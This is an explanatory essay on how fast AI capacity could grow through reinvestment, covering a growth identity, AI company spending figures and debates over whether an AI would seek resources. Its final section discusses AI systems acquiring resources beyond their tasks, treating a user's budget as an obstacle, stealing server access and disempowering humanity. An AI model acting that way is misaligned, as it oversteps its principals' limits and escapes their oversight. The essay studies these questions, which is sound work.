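# Would an AI reinvest in its own growth, and how fast could automated AI research multiply it?

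## How reinvestment sets the speed of growth

In the economics of AI, reinvestment means spending an AI system's output on enlarging the system. A system that writes software or answers customers earns money, which its owner can spend on more computer chips to run more copies of it. The system can also do research that makes its successor cheaper to run or better at its tasks. Both increase output, which leaves more to reinvest. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, explains why this loop differs from ordinary business growth. A firm today can double its machines but can't build twice as many workers to run them, whereas a firm whose workers are AI systems can use its output to add more workers too.

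AI capacity is the amount of useful cognitive work an AI system can do per unit of time. It equals the system's computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which its software uses that power. An operator can double capacity by going from 10,000 chips to 20,000, or by keeping the 10,000 and halving the computation each task needs. Capacity is defined without reference to intelligence because intelligence has no agreed scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord illustrates the problem with chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Units of computing work avoid this ambiguity. The drawback is that growth in capacity may only mean more workers of the same quality. Ord therefore calls such growth a "labour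 explosion", something of a lower bound on what could happen if AI also became cleverer.

An AI factory is an operation in which AI does the research, engineering and management that enlarge its own capacity. Chip companies use the same phrase to mean a data centre. The fully automated version is hypothetical. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, lists three ways such an operation could grow. It could write better software (training methods, data and techniques for running models). It could design better chips, as companies such as Nvidia and TSMC do now. Or it could make more chips, which requires robots to build and run the factories. Software changes take effect soonest, while new chip factories take years.

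### Where the idea comes from

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". His passage gives no rate of growth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) built on this argument by asking how large the returns are on "cognitive reinvestment", which means putting cognitive labour into larger, faster or better-designed minds.

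Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent, but the example separates how much each round of growth returns from how long a round takes, which people confuse when they talk of "explosions".

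In one of his scenarios, returns shrink so fast that AI research fizzles. In another, which he associates with the economist Robin Hanson, the world economy comes to double in somewhere between a month and a year. In the most extreme, an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to far more servers, without waiting for new chip factories. He asked only how fast an AI could grow if it tried, not whether it would want to grow that fast.

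A fully automated AI factory that tripled its capacity within days would be growing faster than most published estimates. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, defines a "fast takeoff" as a dramatic rise in capabilities over "perhaps days or even hours", but does not forecast one. Forethought puts the theoretical speed limit at a doubling of effective training compute (computing power for training, adjusted for better software) "every day or so", compared with about every three months in recent years. Doubling daily would mean tripling in 1.6 days, but Forethought says the real maximum could be lower.

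Central estimates are much slower. 80,000 Hours reports that Tom Davidson of Forethought thought it most likely that automated research would compress three years of AI progress into one, and possible that it would compress ten. Each year, software gains have roughly tripled the number of AI workers a given stock of chips can run, so compressing three years into one would mean tripling every four months, and compressing ten would mean tripling about every five weeks. The same article says that few people now find an overnight explosion plausible. Tripling in days is therefore a hypothesis to test, starting with arithmetic.

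### The growth identity

The reinvestment share, s, is the fraction of its output that an operation uses to expand its capacity. The output may be money, computing power or the AI's own labour. The payback time, P, is how long a unit of capacity takes to produce output worth its own cost, after subtracting electricity and other running expenses.

In one day, then, a unit of capacity earns 1/P of what another unit costs. An operation with K units earns enough to buy K/P more, and if it spends the share s on expansion it buys sK/P. Meanwhile a fraction d of the existing stock wears out. Dividing the net addition by K gives the growth rate:

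g = s/P − d

At a steady growth rate the tripling time is ln 3 divided by g, and ln 3 is about 1.10.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a small example that fits the identity. An operation with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output each period and reinvests 2 of them. Its payback time is ten periods and its reinvestment share is one tenth, so it grows by 1% a period. At that pace it triples after about 110 periods.

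Tripling in seven days requires a growth rate of 1.10/7, or about 0.157 a day. Ignoring wear, the required payback time is the reinvestment share, s, divided by that rate. The table shows this time for three reinvestment shares, with two slower triplings for comparison.

| Tripling time | Growth rate per day | Payback needed if s = 1 | Payback needed if s = 1/2 | Payback needed if s = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
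| 7 days | 0.157 | 6.4 days | 3.2 days | 0.64 days |
| 30 days | 0.037 | 27 days | 14 days | 2.7 days |
| 1 year | 0.003 | 332 days | 166 days | 33 days |

To triple its capacity in about a week, an AI factory that reinvested a tenth of its output would have to earn back the full price of its chips, buildings and power supply about every fifteen hours. Most businesses would consider an investment good if it paid for itself in two years. At that payback time, even reinvesting all output makes capacity grow at a continuous rate of only 0.5 a year, which triples it in 2.2 years. The payback time therefore limits how fast capacity can grow, and reinvesting only a small share of output can make growth slow even when the payback time is short.

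Depreciation matters mainly when growth is slow. If equipment loses a fifth of its value each year, the operation that triples every week has its growth rate reduced by only about 0.0005 a day, from 0.157. The operation with the two-year payback loses two fifths of its growth rate and takes 3.7 years to triple. If it reinvested only 40% of its output, it would just replace worn-out equipment and would not grow.

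80,000 Hours supposes that an AI chip costs about $2 an hour to run and does work worth $20 or even $200 an hour. If the whole $2 is the purchase price spread over four years, the chip costs about $70,000. It would then pay for itself in 146 days at $20 an hour and in 15 days at $200. Either would be an exceptionally good investment by ordinary standards, but neither meets the target of paying back in under a week.

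*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 essay series on the physical limits to growth, makes a more generous calculation. It assumes AI that matches human workers while using roughly as much computation as a human brain. On its central estimate, one server would then replace over a hundred workers and pay for itself in about a week, while a $30,000 humanoid robot would take about six weeks. With a one-week payback and all income reinvested (s = 1), the identity implies that capacity triples in just under eight days.

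Yet the same essay concludes that a fully automated economy, reinvesting everything, would double in about a year. The server's payback time is shorter because it leaves out the factories, power stations and machine tools needed to make servers. One buyer can order servers at today's price because those already exist. When all output goes into expansion, they have to multiply as well, and they pay for themselves far more slowly than the server does. The essay includes this whole supply chain by using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, and it holds technology fixed apart from the automation. An argument from high profits to rapid growth is weakest where it sets the P in the identity, which has to cover the equipment used to make other equipment.

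When the identity describes a single company, growth in that company's capacity may not add to the world's, because the company can rent chips that someone else was using. The value of s can also exceed one, because the company can spend more than it earns for as long as investors cover the difference. The identity also assumes that money turns into working capacity at once, so delivery delays make real growth slower than the formula implies.

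### Exponential growth and faster kinds

If s, P and d stay constant, growth is exponential, meaning capacity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. A factory whose capacity triples every week goes from 1 unit to 3, 9 and then 27 in three weeks, and passes 59,000 in ten.

Growth becomes faster than exponential when the growth rate itself rises, for instance because each expansion shortens the payback time of the next. Ord gives the example of monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. Capacity that starts at 100 grows to 110, 132 and 172, and a fourth month at 40% would bring it to 240. Capacity on any given date is still finite, however long the pattern lasts.

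Some equations go further and reach infinity by a fixed date. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, described one in 1985. In it, AI takes over the research that doubles computing speed, so each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. Speed therefore reaches 8 times its starting level after three and a half years, and the equation has no finite value at year four. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. Modellers expect growth to hit some limit first, and use the curve to describe the period before that. Ord also shows that reaching infinity requires the time for each round of research to shrink towards zero, which is hard to achieve with real machines.

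Human population growth has accelerated over history. In Davidson and colleagues' rounded figures, the population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people grew more food and also found better ways to farm, so the means of supporting people grew faster than the population. But a record like this doesn't show how growth will continue. Growth rates rise in both Ord's monthly series and Solomonoff's, and a few good quarters at an AI company could fit either series, or the steep early part of a curve that soon flattens.

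### Elasticity and diminishing returns

Whether growth speeds up usually depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If 1% more chips bring 0.8% more revenue, the elasticity of revenue with respect to chips is 0.8.

Suppose the input in the 200-unit example doubles to 400, and a tenth of the output is still reinvested. If output also doubles, to 40, the operation adds 4 units to 400 and keeps growing at 1%. If output rises only to 30, growth falls to 0.75%, and if it reaches 60, growth rises to 1.5%. Doubling the input therefore raises the growth rate only if output more than doubles.

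For research, the corresponding number is the return to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Effort is counted cumulatively because technology builds on all earlier work. A year of work by 200 people counts as twice the effort of a year of work by 100.

Growth can accelerate despite diminishing returns. If r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.8 times as much research as the one before, because the easiest ideas have already been found. But if AI does all the research, each doubling also doubles the research workforce on the same chips, so the next doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. If r = 0.8, the research needed grows 2.4-fold with each doubling, and each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last. In this simplest model, growth accelerates only if r is above 1.

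Returns could be much worse. In the pessimistic case Yudkowsky describes, results grow only with the logarithm of the work, on the grounds that most search problems get exponentially larger. With 1,000 units of work, the first round of self-improvement yields 6.908 units. Adding those to the original 1,000 and trying again yields 6.915, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing.

Markets have diminishing returns too. An extra AI worker is worth a great deal when there are few, and much less when everyone already has a hundred PhDs checking every tiny decision, as 80,000 Hours imagines. At some point another chip earns less than it costs to make. The payback time would lengthen as the factory grew, even if the chips and software kept improving.

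### Acceleration, starting speed and room to grow

People debating an intelligence explosion often treat three questions as one: whether growth accelerates, how fast it is at the start, and how far it can go. Davidson and colleagues add two more questions, how suddenly AI takes over the research and how high the growth rate eventually climbs. They try to answer only whether growth accelerates.

Whether growth accelerates and how fast it starts are separate questions. Imagine a factory whose capacity at the end of successive weeks is 1, 4, 9 and 16. It triples in the first five days, but the next tripling takes nine days and the one after that takes fifteen, so its growth is slowing from the start. Solomonoff's machine accelerates continuously but takes two years to double for the first time. We therefore can't infer the first week's growth from an estimate that r exceeds 1. That growth depends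 on the reinvestment share and payback time when the factory opens. Ord adds that acceleration isn't necessary for danger, since a constant tenfold speed-up of today's research would produce a decade of progress every year.

How far growth can go depends on physical limits. Forethought estimates, with wide uncertainty, that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, chip technology by about six, and chip production by about five using energy captured on Earth. Twelve orders of magnitude is about 25 triplings. A single tripling is a small part of that, but a factory that tripled weekly through software alone would reach the limit in less than six months. Software has improved about threefold each year for the past five years, so an AI factory that tripled in a week on the same chips would have to improve software about fifty times as fast.

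## How much AI companies put back into AI

In the growth identity, the reinvestment share s is a single number, but AI companies don't publish one. While people own the AI, the share results from many separate decisions. Executives sign contracts for chips years ahead, managers divide those chips between research and paying customers, and engineers choose which research tasks to assign to the company's own models.

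These decisions determine three shares. The money share is what a company spends on AI capacity, divided by its revenue. The compute share is the fraction of its computing power that it keeps for research. The AI-labour share is the fraction of its models' work that goes into AI research, which includes debugging training code but not answering a customer's tax question. Any of the three could stand in for s, but they can move in opposite directions.

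### Anthropic's accounts

The best recent figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the maker of the Claude models filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic reports its total spending on computing but not how it divides the computing power. The research figures below are Tom's Hardware's estimates from the filing's expense lines, published in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The percentages are calculated from the figures.

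| | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Total computing bill | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Part used for training, research and internal work (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| All compute as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% |
| Research compute as a share of revenue | 103% | 36% |
| Research compute as a share of all compute | 52% | 66% |

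Anthropic's spending on research compute rose over the year as a share of its computing bill but fell as a share of its revenue. Research went from about half of the computing bill to two thirds. Spending on research compute grew fivefold while revenue grew fourteenfold, so research compute went from costing slightly more than the company's revenue to costing a little over a third of it.

None of these percentages is exactly s. Anthropic mostly rents its computing power, so the bill combines rent on existing capacity with payment for more. A company whose bill never changed would still have a money share well above zero, even though its hardware wasn't growing. The bill also excludes researchers' pay, and "internal work" includes whatever Claude does for Anthropic's own offices.

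Growth in the compute bill is a better guide to how fast the company is expanding. The bill rose 3.8-fold in a year, or tripled about every ten months. That is very fast for a business of this size, but about forty times slower than tripling in a week. A dollar also doesn't always buy the same amount of computing. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took on $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. Its compute bill rose from 48% to 58% of revenue in one quarter, while part of that spending bought less computing per dollar.

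The AI-labour share is the hardest to estimate. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. That figure doesn't measure how much of Claude's total work goes into the codebase, because Claude could write nearly all of Anthropic's code while doing nearly all of its work for customers.

Anthropic's computing costs give a rough range for the share of Claude's labour that goes into AI research. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and at most $0.64 billion on free access. The remaining $5.93 billion went on training, experiments and running Claude for Anthropic's own research, in undisclosed proportions. If running Claude for research took a tenth of that remainder, about 16% of Claude's labour, measured by its computing cost, went into AI research;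 if it took half, about 50% did. Managers could move from the first case to the second by switching chips from experiments to coding agents, and the share of computing spending that goes to research and training would stay at 66%.

Outsiders can't narrow the range without more data from the companies. How research spending is split between people, data, experiments and running models is one of the biggest unknowns in judging whether AI progress will speed itself up, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

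### What OpenAI's research budget bought

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has postponed its stock-market listing to 2027, so outsiders have to reconstruct its spending from press reports. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI did this for 2024. It took reported totals for OpenAI's computing costs, then estimated the cost of training each model OpenAI released or published between April 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so its cloud bills covered nearly all its computing power.

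The result was about $5 billion for research and development. About $500 million of that, or 10%, paid for the final training runs of models such as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explained in a later article that the other 90% went to scaling experiments (which test how results change as models get bigger), generating artificial training data, basic research and similar work. The cost of final training runs is therefore a poor measure of reinvestment, since in this case it would understate spending on research computing by a factor of ten.

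The estimate covers one company in one year, and its inputs are uncertain. Another article from Epoch AI traces OpenAI's figures to projections published by the news site The Information. These list $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", and Epoch AI was unsure what the separate entries meant. If the total was their sum of $4 billion, the final runs took 12.5% of it. Even if the total was off by a billion dollars, most of the research budget would still have gone to finding out what works.

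### Spending more than the company earns

Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2025 was twice its revenue. Investors covered the gap, supplying $13 billion that September, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May. In the company's stock-market listing in November, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). About $2 billion of this went to the company's founders for shares of their own. Business partners bought another $26 billion of shares directly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* names them as Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC.

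Anthropic itself therefore received nearly $118 billion before fees, about three and a half times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. If it spent that sum on capacity within twelve months, along with a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, the money share would be about 270%. With the same payback time, capacity would grow 2.7 times as fast, before wear, as if the company reinvested only its revenue.

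A boost of this size is hard to repeat. If capacity and revenue both triple, investors have to put in about $350 billion the next time to keep the share at 270%, and over $1 trillion after another tripling. If a factory tripled every week, they would have to provide that trillion within two weeks. Outside money can start rapid growth, but the factory's own earnings soon have to pay for nearly all of it.

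Anthropic has also spent little of the money it has raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion by then and still had $131 billion. The interest on its cash alone came to more than $1 billion in the first half of the year, according to Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. The company's operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over nine months. By 2026, then, investors were paying towards future computing rather than current computing. Anthropic had about $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027.

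Some of the outside money that AI companies raise comes from other AI companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes how Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power, compete with it and resell Claude. When Google buys Anthropic's shares and Anthropic pays Google for chips, part of Google's money returns to Google. Anthropic's accounts show outside financing, but for the industry as a whole, it is partly one company's earnings going back into AI through another. Adding up what each company puts into AI would therefore count some dollars twice.

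### What moves the share

Serving customers helps fund research, but it also uses chips that research could use. In the first half of 2025, each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in $1.14. A year later, it brought in $6.80. At that average rate, moving $1 billion of computing from research to customers would have added almost $7 billion to revenue. The true figure would have been lower, since additional customers might have paid less and resellers keep a share. But Anthropic says demand exceeded its computing power, so at least some of those customers were waiting.

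The company still kept about two thirds of the computing for research. Although the sacrifice had grown roughly sixfold in a year, the company chose to make more of it. That is hard to explain unless its managers expect research to earn much more later or fear what would happen if they stopped.

On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep a large share of its chips on research even when customers offer more for them.

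Rivalry can also hold back research. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, money it could otherwise have reinvested. Epoch AI points out that when most of the spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works can reproduce it for a fraction of the original cost. This makes being first less of an advantage, and in principle it could persuade companies to wait for someone else's results. Anthropic's fivefold increase in research computing suggests that, so far, rivalry has done more to encourage research than to discourage it.

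How cheaply a company can raise money matters just as much. In September 2025, Anthropic sold about 7% of itself for $13 billion. In November 2026, it sold a stake of about the same size for $107 billion, about eight times as much.

Investors could withdraw such terms quickly. When Anthropic listed in November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and an analyst quoted in the article describes widespread worry about whether AI spending will earn a return. Anthropic's shares still sold above their planned price range. This suggests that investors had become more nervous about AI in general but were still willing to finance Anthropic on generous terms.

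A fall in demand wouldn't lower the money share at once, and might raise it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own payments are largely fixed. Suppose its revenue dropped 25% from its third-quarter pace, to $51 billion a year. The $70.7 billion due under existing commitments would then equal 139% of revenue, even though the company hadn't decided to reinvest more. Anthropic could end its contract with SpaceXAI for Nvidia chips, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. It can end most of its other large contracts only if the supplier fails to deliver or breaks the terms.

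Owners might also want to take profits out as dividends, which would lower the share of money put back into AI. This is not an immediate prospect at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz titles one part of his commentary "There Will Be No Dividends". Shareholders who want cash can sell their stock to someone else, as the founders did in November, without reducing the company's budget. That works as long as other people want the stock, which they may not once growth slows.

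Outside shareholders would also struggle to force a change. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a special share that carries no claim on profits, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must by law weigh its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. These arrangements protect a high reinvestment share from shareholders who would prefer a dividend, and would equally protect a decision to cut research for the sake of safety.

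Taxes probably matter less than one might expect while companies spend nearly everything they take in. A profit tax collects little from a company that makes no profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Taxes on chips or electricity would have an effect sooner, because each unit of capacity would take longer to pay for itself. This would raise P in the identity without changing s.

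Regulators could limit the share that AI companies reinvest by restricting training. They could also delay the release of new models, which would delay the revenue that pays for the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues think political and regulatory limits could substantially slow the use of AI even if AI became technically able to accelerate its own development.

### Slowing down by choice

Owners can also lower the share because they think growth is dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 over safety concerns. A pause frees chips, and the company can use them to serve customers, use them for safety research or leave them idle. If the company uses them to serve customers, the compute share falls.

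A pause in training need not reduce the share of its money that a company puts back into AI. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon oblige it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the computing power. New capacity would keep arriving during a pause, so the company's hardware would grow even while its software was held back. To stop hardware growth as well, a company would have to stop ordering chips years before the pause.

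Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for a longer slowdown. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he writes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers use the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). When Anthropic went public, he promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

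On Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus is more guarded. He says Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down further only if the whole industry does. That would be consistent with a business plan that depends on automating AI research before rivals do. The pauses show that owners sometimes reduce the research share. It is still untested whether any of them would keep it down for a year while competitors carried on.

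### Forecasts that assume a share

Forecasters who need a reinvestment share usually have to assume one, and their results can depend heavily on it. For example, a commenter on the LessWrong post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* supposes that "50% of AI is reinvested in further AI R&D" when considering what might speed up the slow takeoff they had earlier predicted. The post discusses a common definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and argues that AI could advance gradually and still affect the economy suddenly.

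The commenter reasons that few people do AI research, and that even in ten or twenty years they might number only in the millions, in a world of billions. If half of all AI labour went into AI research, AI would noticeably speed up its own progress once its total output matched that of millions of people. If AI labour were instead spread across jobs the way human labour is, this would happen only once its output matched that of billions.

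Suppose there are 2 million human researchers. If 50% of AI labour goes into research, as assumed, AI matches their research labour when its total labour equals that of 4 million people. If the share is 5%, the total has to equal 40 million people, and if it is 0.1%, 2 billion. In the commenter's simplest example, AI output triples every year. Because that growth is exponential, lowering the share from 50% to 5% delays the match by only about two years, and lowering it to 0.1% delays it by nearly six.

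The comment gives reasons to expect a later date. AI researchers may earn 10 or even 100 times a typical wage. If wages reflect the value of their work, 2 million of them count as 20 million to 200 million ordinary workers, and AI has to match that larger total. Extra researchers also need extra computers for their experiments, so doubling the labour doesn't double the results.

The commenter assumes the 50% figure without giving evidence. It is at the top of the 16% to 50% range worked out above for Claude. But that range rests on guesses about one company, and the commenter means all the AI in the world, including the models that banks and hospitals run for their own purposes. Anthropic's 66% doesn't support the assumption either, because it is a share of computing power and includes all the training and experiments.

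Another approach derives the speed of growth from past revenue and investment. Let x be the annual output of AI and I the annual investment in improving it, both as fractions of world output. A simple accelerating model is

dx/dt = r · I^(1+B)

where r sets the pace and B the degree of acceleration. If B is above zero, doubling the investment more than doubles the gain. A value of about 0.5 roughly fits the long history of world output.

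Round numbers for 2021 give an estimate of r. AI revenue was growing by about $10 billion a year on investment of about $100 billion, in a world economy of about $100 trillion. So dx/dt is 0.0001 and I is 0.001, which gives an r of about 3. If AI produced as much as the whole world economy does today and reinvested all of it, I would equal x, and x would start at 1. Like Solomonoff's equation, this one would reach infinity in a finite time, here 1/(B × r) years, or about eight months.

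The wait is eight months only if AI reinvests everything. If it reinvests a constant share s, I equals s times x, and the wait is multiplied by 1/s^1.5. With the same technology, the wait is nearly two years if AI reinvests half and 21 years if it reinvests a tenth. An error in the share matters far more here than in the LessWrong comment, because the share affects every step of growth, not just the date when growth begins to speed up.

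The estimate of past investment has a similar effect. Totals for AI investment in 2021 included a lot of spending that had little to do with improving the leading models. If only $10 billion of the $100 billion produced the growth in revenue, each dollar produced much more growth than the total suggests, and r is 100. With full reinvestment, the eight months then fall to about a week.

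## What an AI would reinvest if it controlled its own output

People currently decide how much AI companies reinvest in AI. Suppose an AI system controlled its own earnings and chose each day how much to spend on more capacity and how much on whatever else it was trying to achieve. The share it reinvested would depend on its goals. A goal here means an outcome that the system's behaviour works towards, whether or not the system feels anything.

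Many researchers expect an AI's exact goal to have little effect on how much it reinvests, because more resources help with almost any goal. If they are right, an AI that controlled its own output would reinvest nearly all of it (s close to 1), at least at first.

### Why almost any goal seems to favour growth

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, and protect themselves from harm. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

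The philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued that the same means are useful for many different final goals, an idea he called instrumental convergence. He combined it with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a highly intelligent system could have any goal. If both ideas are right, we can predict that an AI will gather resources even if we don't know what it wants them for. Yudkowsky takes the same view, and *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of his book with Nate Soares, says that whatever you want, "you can probably better achieve it if you make yourself smarter". How much getting smarter helps depends on the returns to cognitive reinvestment, which Yudkowsky asked about in 2013.

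Suppose an AI wants to calculate as many digits of pi as it can in ten years, and its capacity has a payback time of one year and never wears out. A chip it buys in year two will pay for itself several times over before the deadline, so buying the chip produces more digits in total than calculating straight away, but one it buys in the last six months won't earn back its cost. The AI therefore does best to reinvest everything until one payback time (here, one year) before the deadline, and then spend everything on pi.

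An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi would multiply its capacity by about 8,100 if it reinvested all its output for nine years. In the tenth year, it would calculate about 810 times as many digits as it would have in all ten years by working on pi from the start. The same calculation works for other goals, so the argument seems to apply to nearly all of them.

### Deadlines and limits

An AI whose deadline is less than one payback time away should not invest in growth, so urgent goals don't favour growth. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would delay the milk.

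A limited goal favours growth only if the job is large. Suppose the payback time is again one year. If the job would take the AI's present hardware six months, the AI should do it without reinvesting. If the job would take a hundred years, the fastest plan is to reinvest 100% of its output for about 4.6 years, then reinvest nothing and work on the job for one year. The AI would finish in about 5.6 years and have no further use for growth.

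A limited goal may be harder to specify than it looks. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, describes a powerful AI whose task is to clean the dust from exactly one room. It could use a large share of the world's resources rechecking its work, because each check slightly reduces the chance that it missed a speck. To avoid this, the goal has to define when the room is clean enough.

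Some goals conflict directly with growth. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists a few, such as using as few resources as possible. It treats these as rare exceptions, though a designer could choose one on purpose.

Most AI systems in use today work on tasks that people assign. In a language-model agent, for example, a language model plans how to meet a user's objective and other software carries out the plan. The user normally sets the budget and decides when the work is finished. If the agent keeps to those terms, the user determines its reinvestment share. The share could still be high, since a user might ask an agent to run a growing company. The argument from drives applies once an agent treats the budget as an obstacle, and whether it does depends on how well it was trained to respect such limits.

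### Useful things that agents don't pursue

Being a billionaire would help the philosopher Gallow pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take. Similarly, Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that he has plenty of uses for the money he could get by robbing a bank, but he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

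The philosopher Thorstad separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that such agents will pursue power, and the strongest is that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Warnings of catastrophe depend on the strongest claim, but he argues that the usual arguments establish much less.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with this criticism. They compare AIs to states, which often seek power without obliterating all their competitors.

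We can forecast growth without assuming that an AI would cause a catastrophe, but we have to estimate how much of its income it would reinvest. Knowing that it would find extra capacity useful isn't enough, because such an AI could lawfully reinvest half of its income for decades, or a twentieth. The factory would grow ten times as fast in the first case.

Gallow tests the general argument by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires and asks which choices would be rational for her. If Sia has two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings her more resources.

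With three or more options, Sia is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An option with many possible results is worth their average to her, and an average of many random values is usually middling. An option with one certain result may be worth a great deal to her or very little, so it more often comes out best. In Gallow's illustration with three options, she chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. This tendency may work against self-improvement, because Sia can't easily predict what she would do with a better mind.

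Gallow does find a bias that could favour investment. Suppose that each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and she values them at random, the first is her favourite one time in ten, so she waits nine times out of ten. Buying capacity resembles waiting, since it gives up something today for a wider choice later. But Gallow shows that such a bias needn't protect Sia or her property. If surviving a round of Russian roulette brought her another choice and the safe option ended her choices, the same bias would favour playing roulette.

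Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove the general argument mathematically. In 2021 they showed that, for most ways of assigning rewards in certain simple environments, the best policy keeps options open and avoids shutdown. They conjectured that such policies would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad objects that the proof relies on counting states. If we replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep forever, the same theorem would imply that most agents would go there and stay. If a sophisticated agent would see no real difference between counting sheep and being switched off, then we can learn little about what it will do from the number of states.

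Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies that both critics mainly show that the argument lacks support, not that it is false. In his model, an agent values each position by the best plan available from there, so a position that offers everything another does and more can't be worse for any goal. This preserves part of the original argument. But Tarsney also proves that many options can't be ranked by power unless we know something about the agent's goals. He expects the argument to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

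Reinvesting and spending now often can't be ranked by power, because money that buys a chip can't also pay for today's project. How much this matters depends on the payback time. If it is one week, the AI soon has its money back and still owns the chip, so it has lost only a week. Almost any patient agent would accept that, but many would refuse to wait ten years. The general argument is therefore most persuasive for the very short payback times that rapid tripling requires.

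Gallow's random draw also poorly describes systems that companies build to sell. He acknowledges that training an AI for a task might well give it a desire to perform that task, but he sets the point aside. Researchers can directly study how training affects a system's goals.

### What experiments show

The experiments that Salib and Thorstad discuss provide only indirect evidence about resource-seeking. Salib describes one from 2022 in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open locked chests in a virtual environment. Each key opened one chest, and during training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers then put the agent in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

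The agent gathered more of a resource, keys, than its task required, though nobody had told it to. It kept collecting them because doing so had always helped in training, not because it had worked out that they might be useful later. Thorstad adds that the agent was a very simple system, and he expects such mistakes to become rarer as models train on a wider range of situations.

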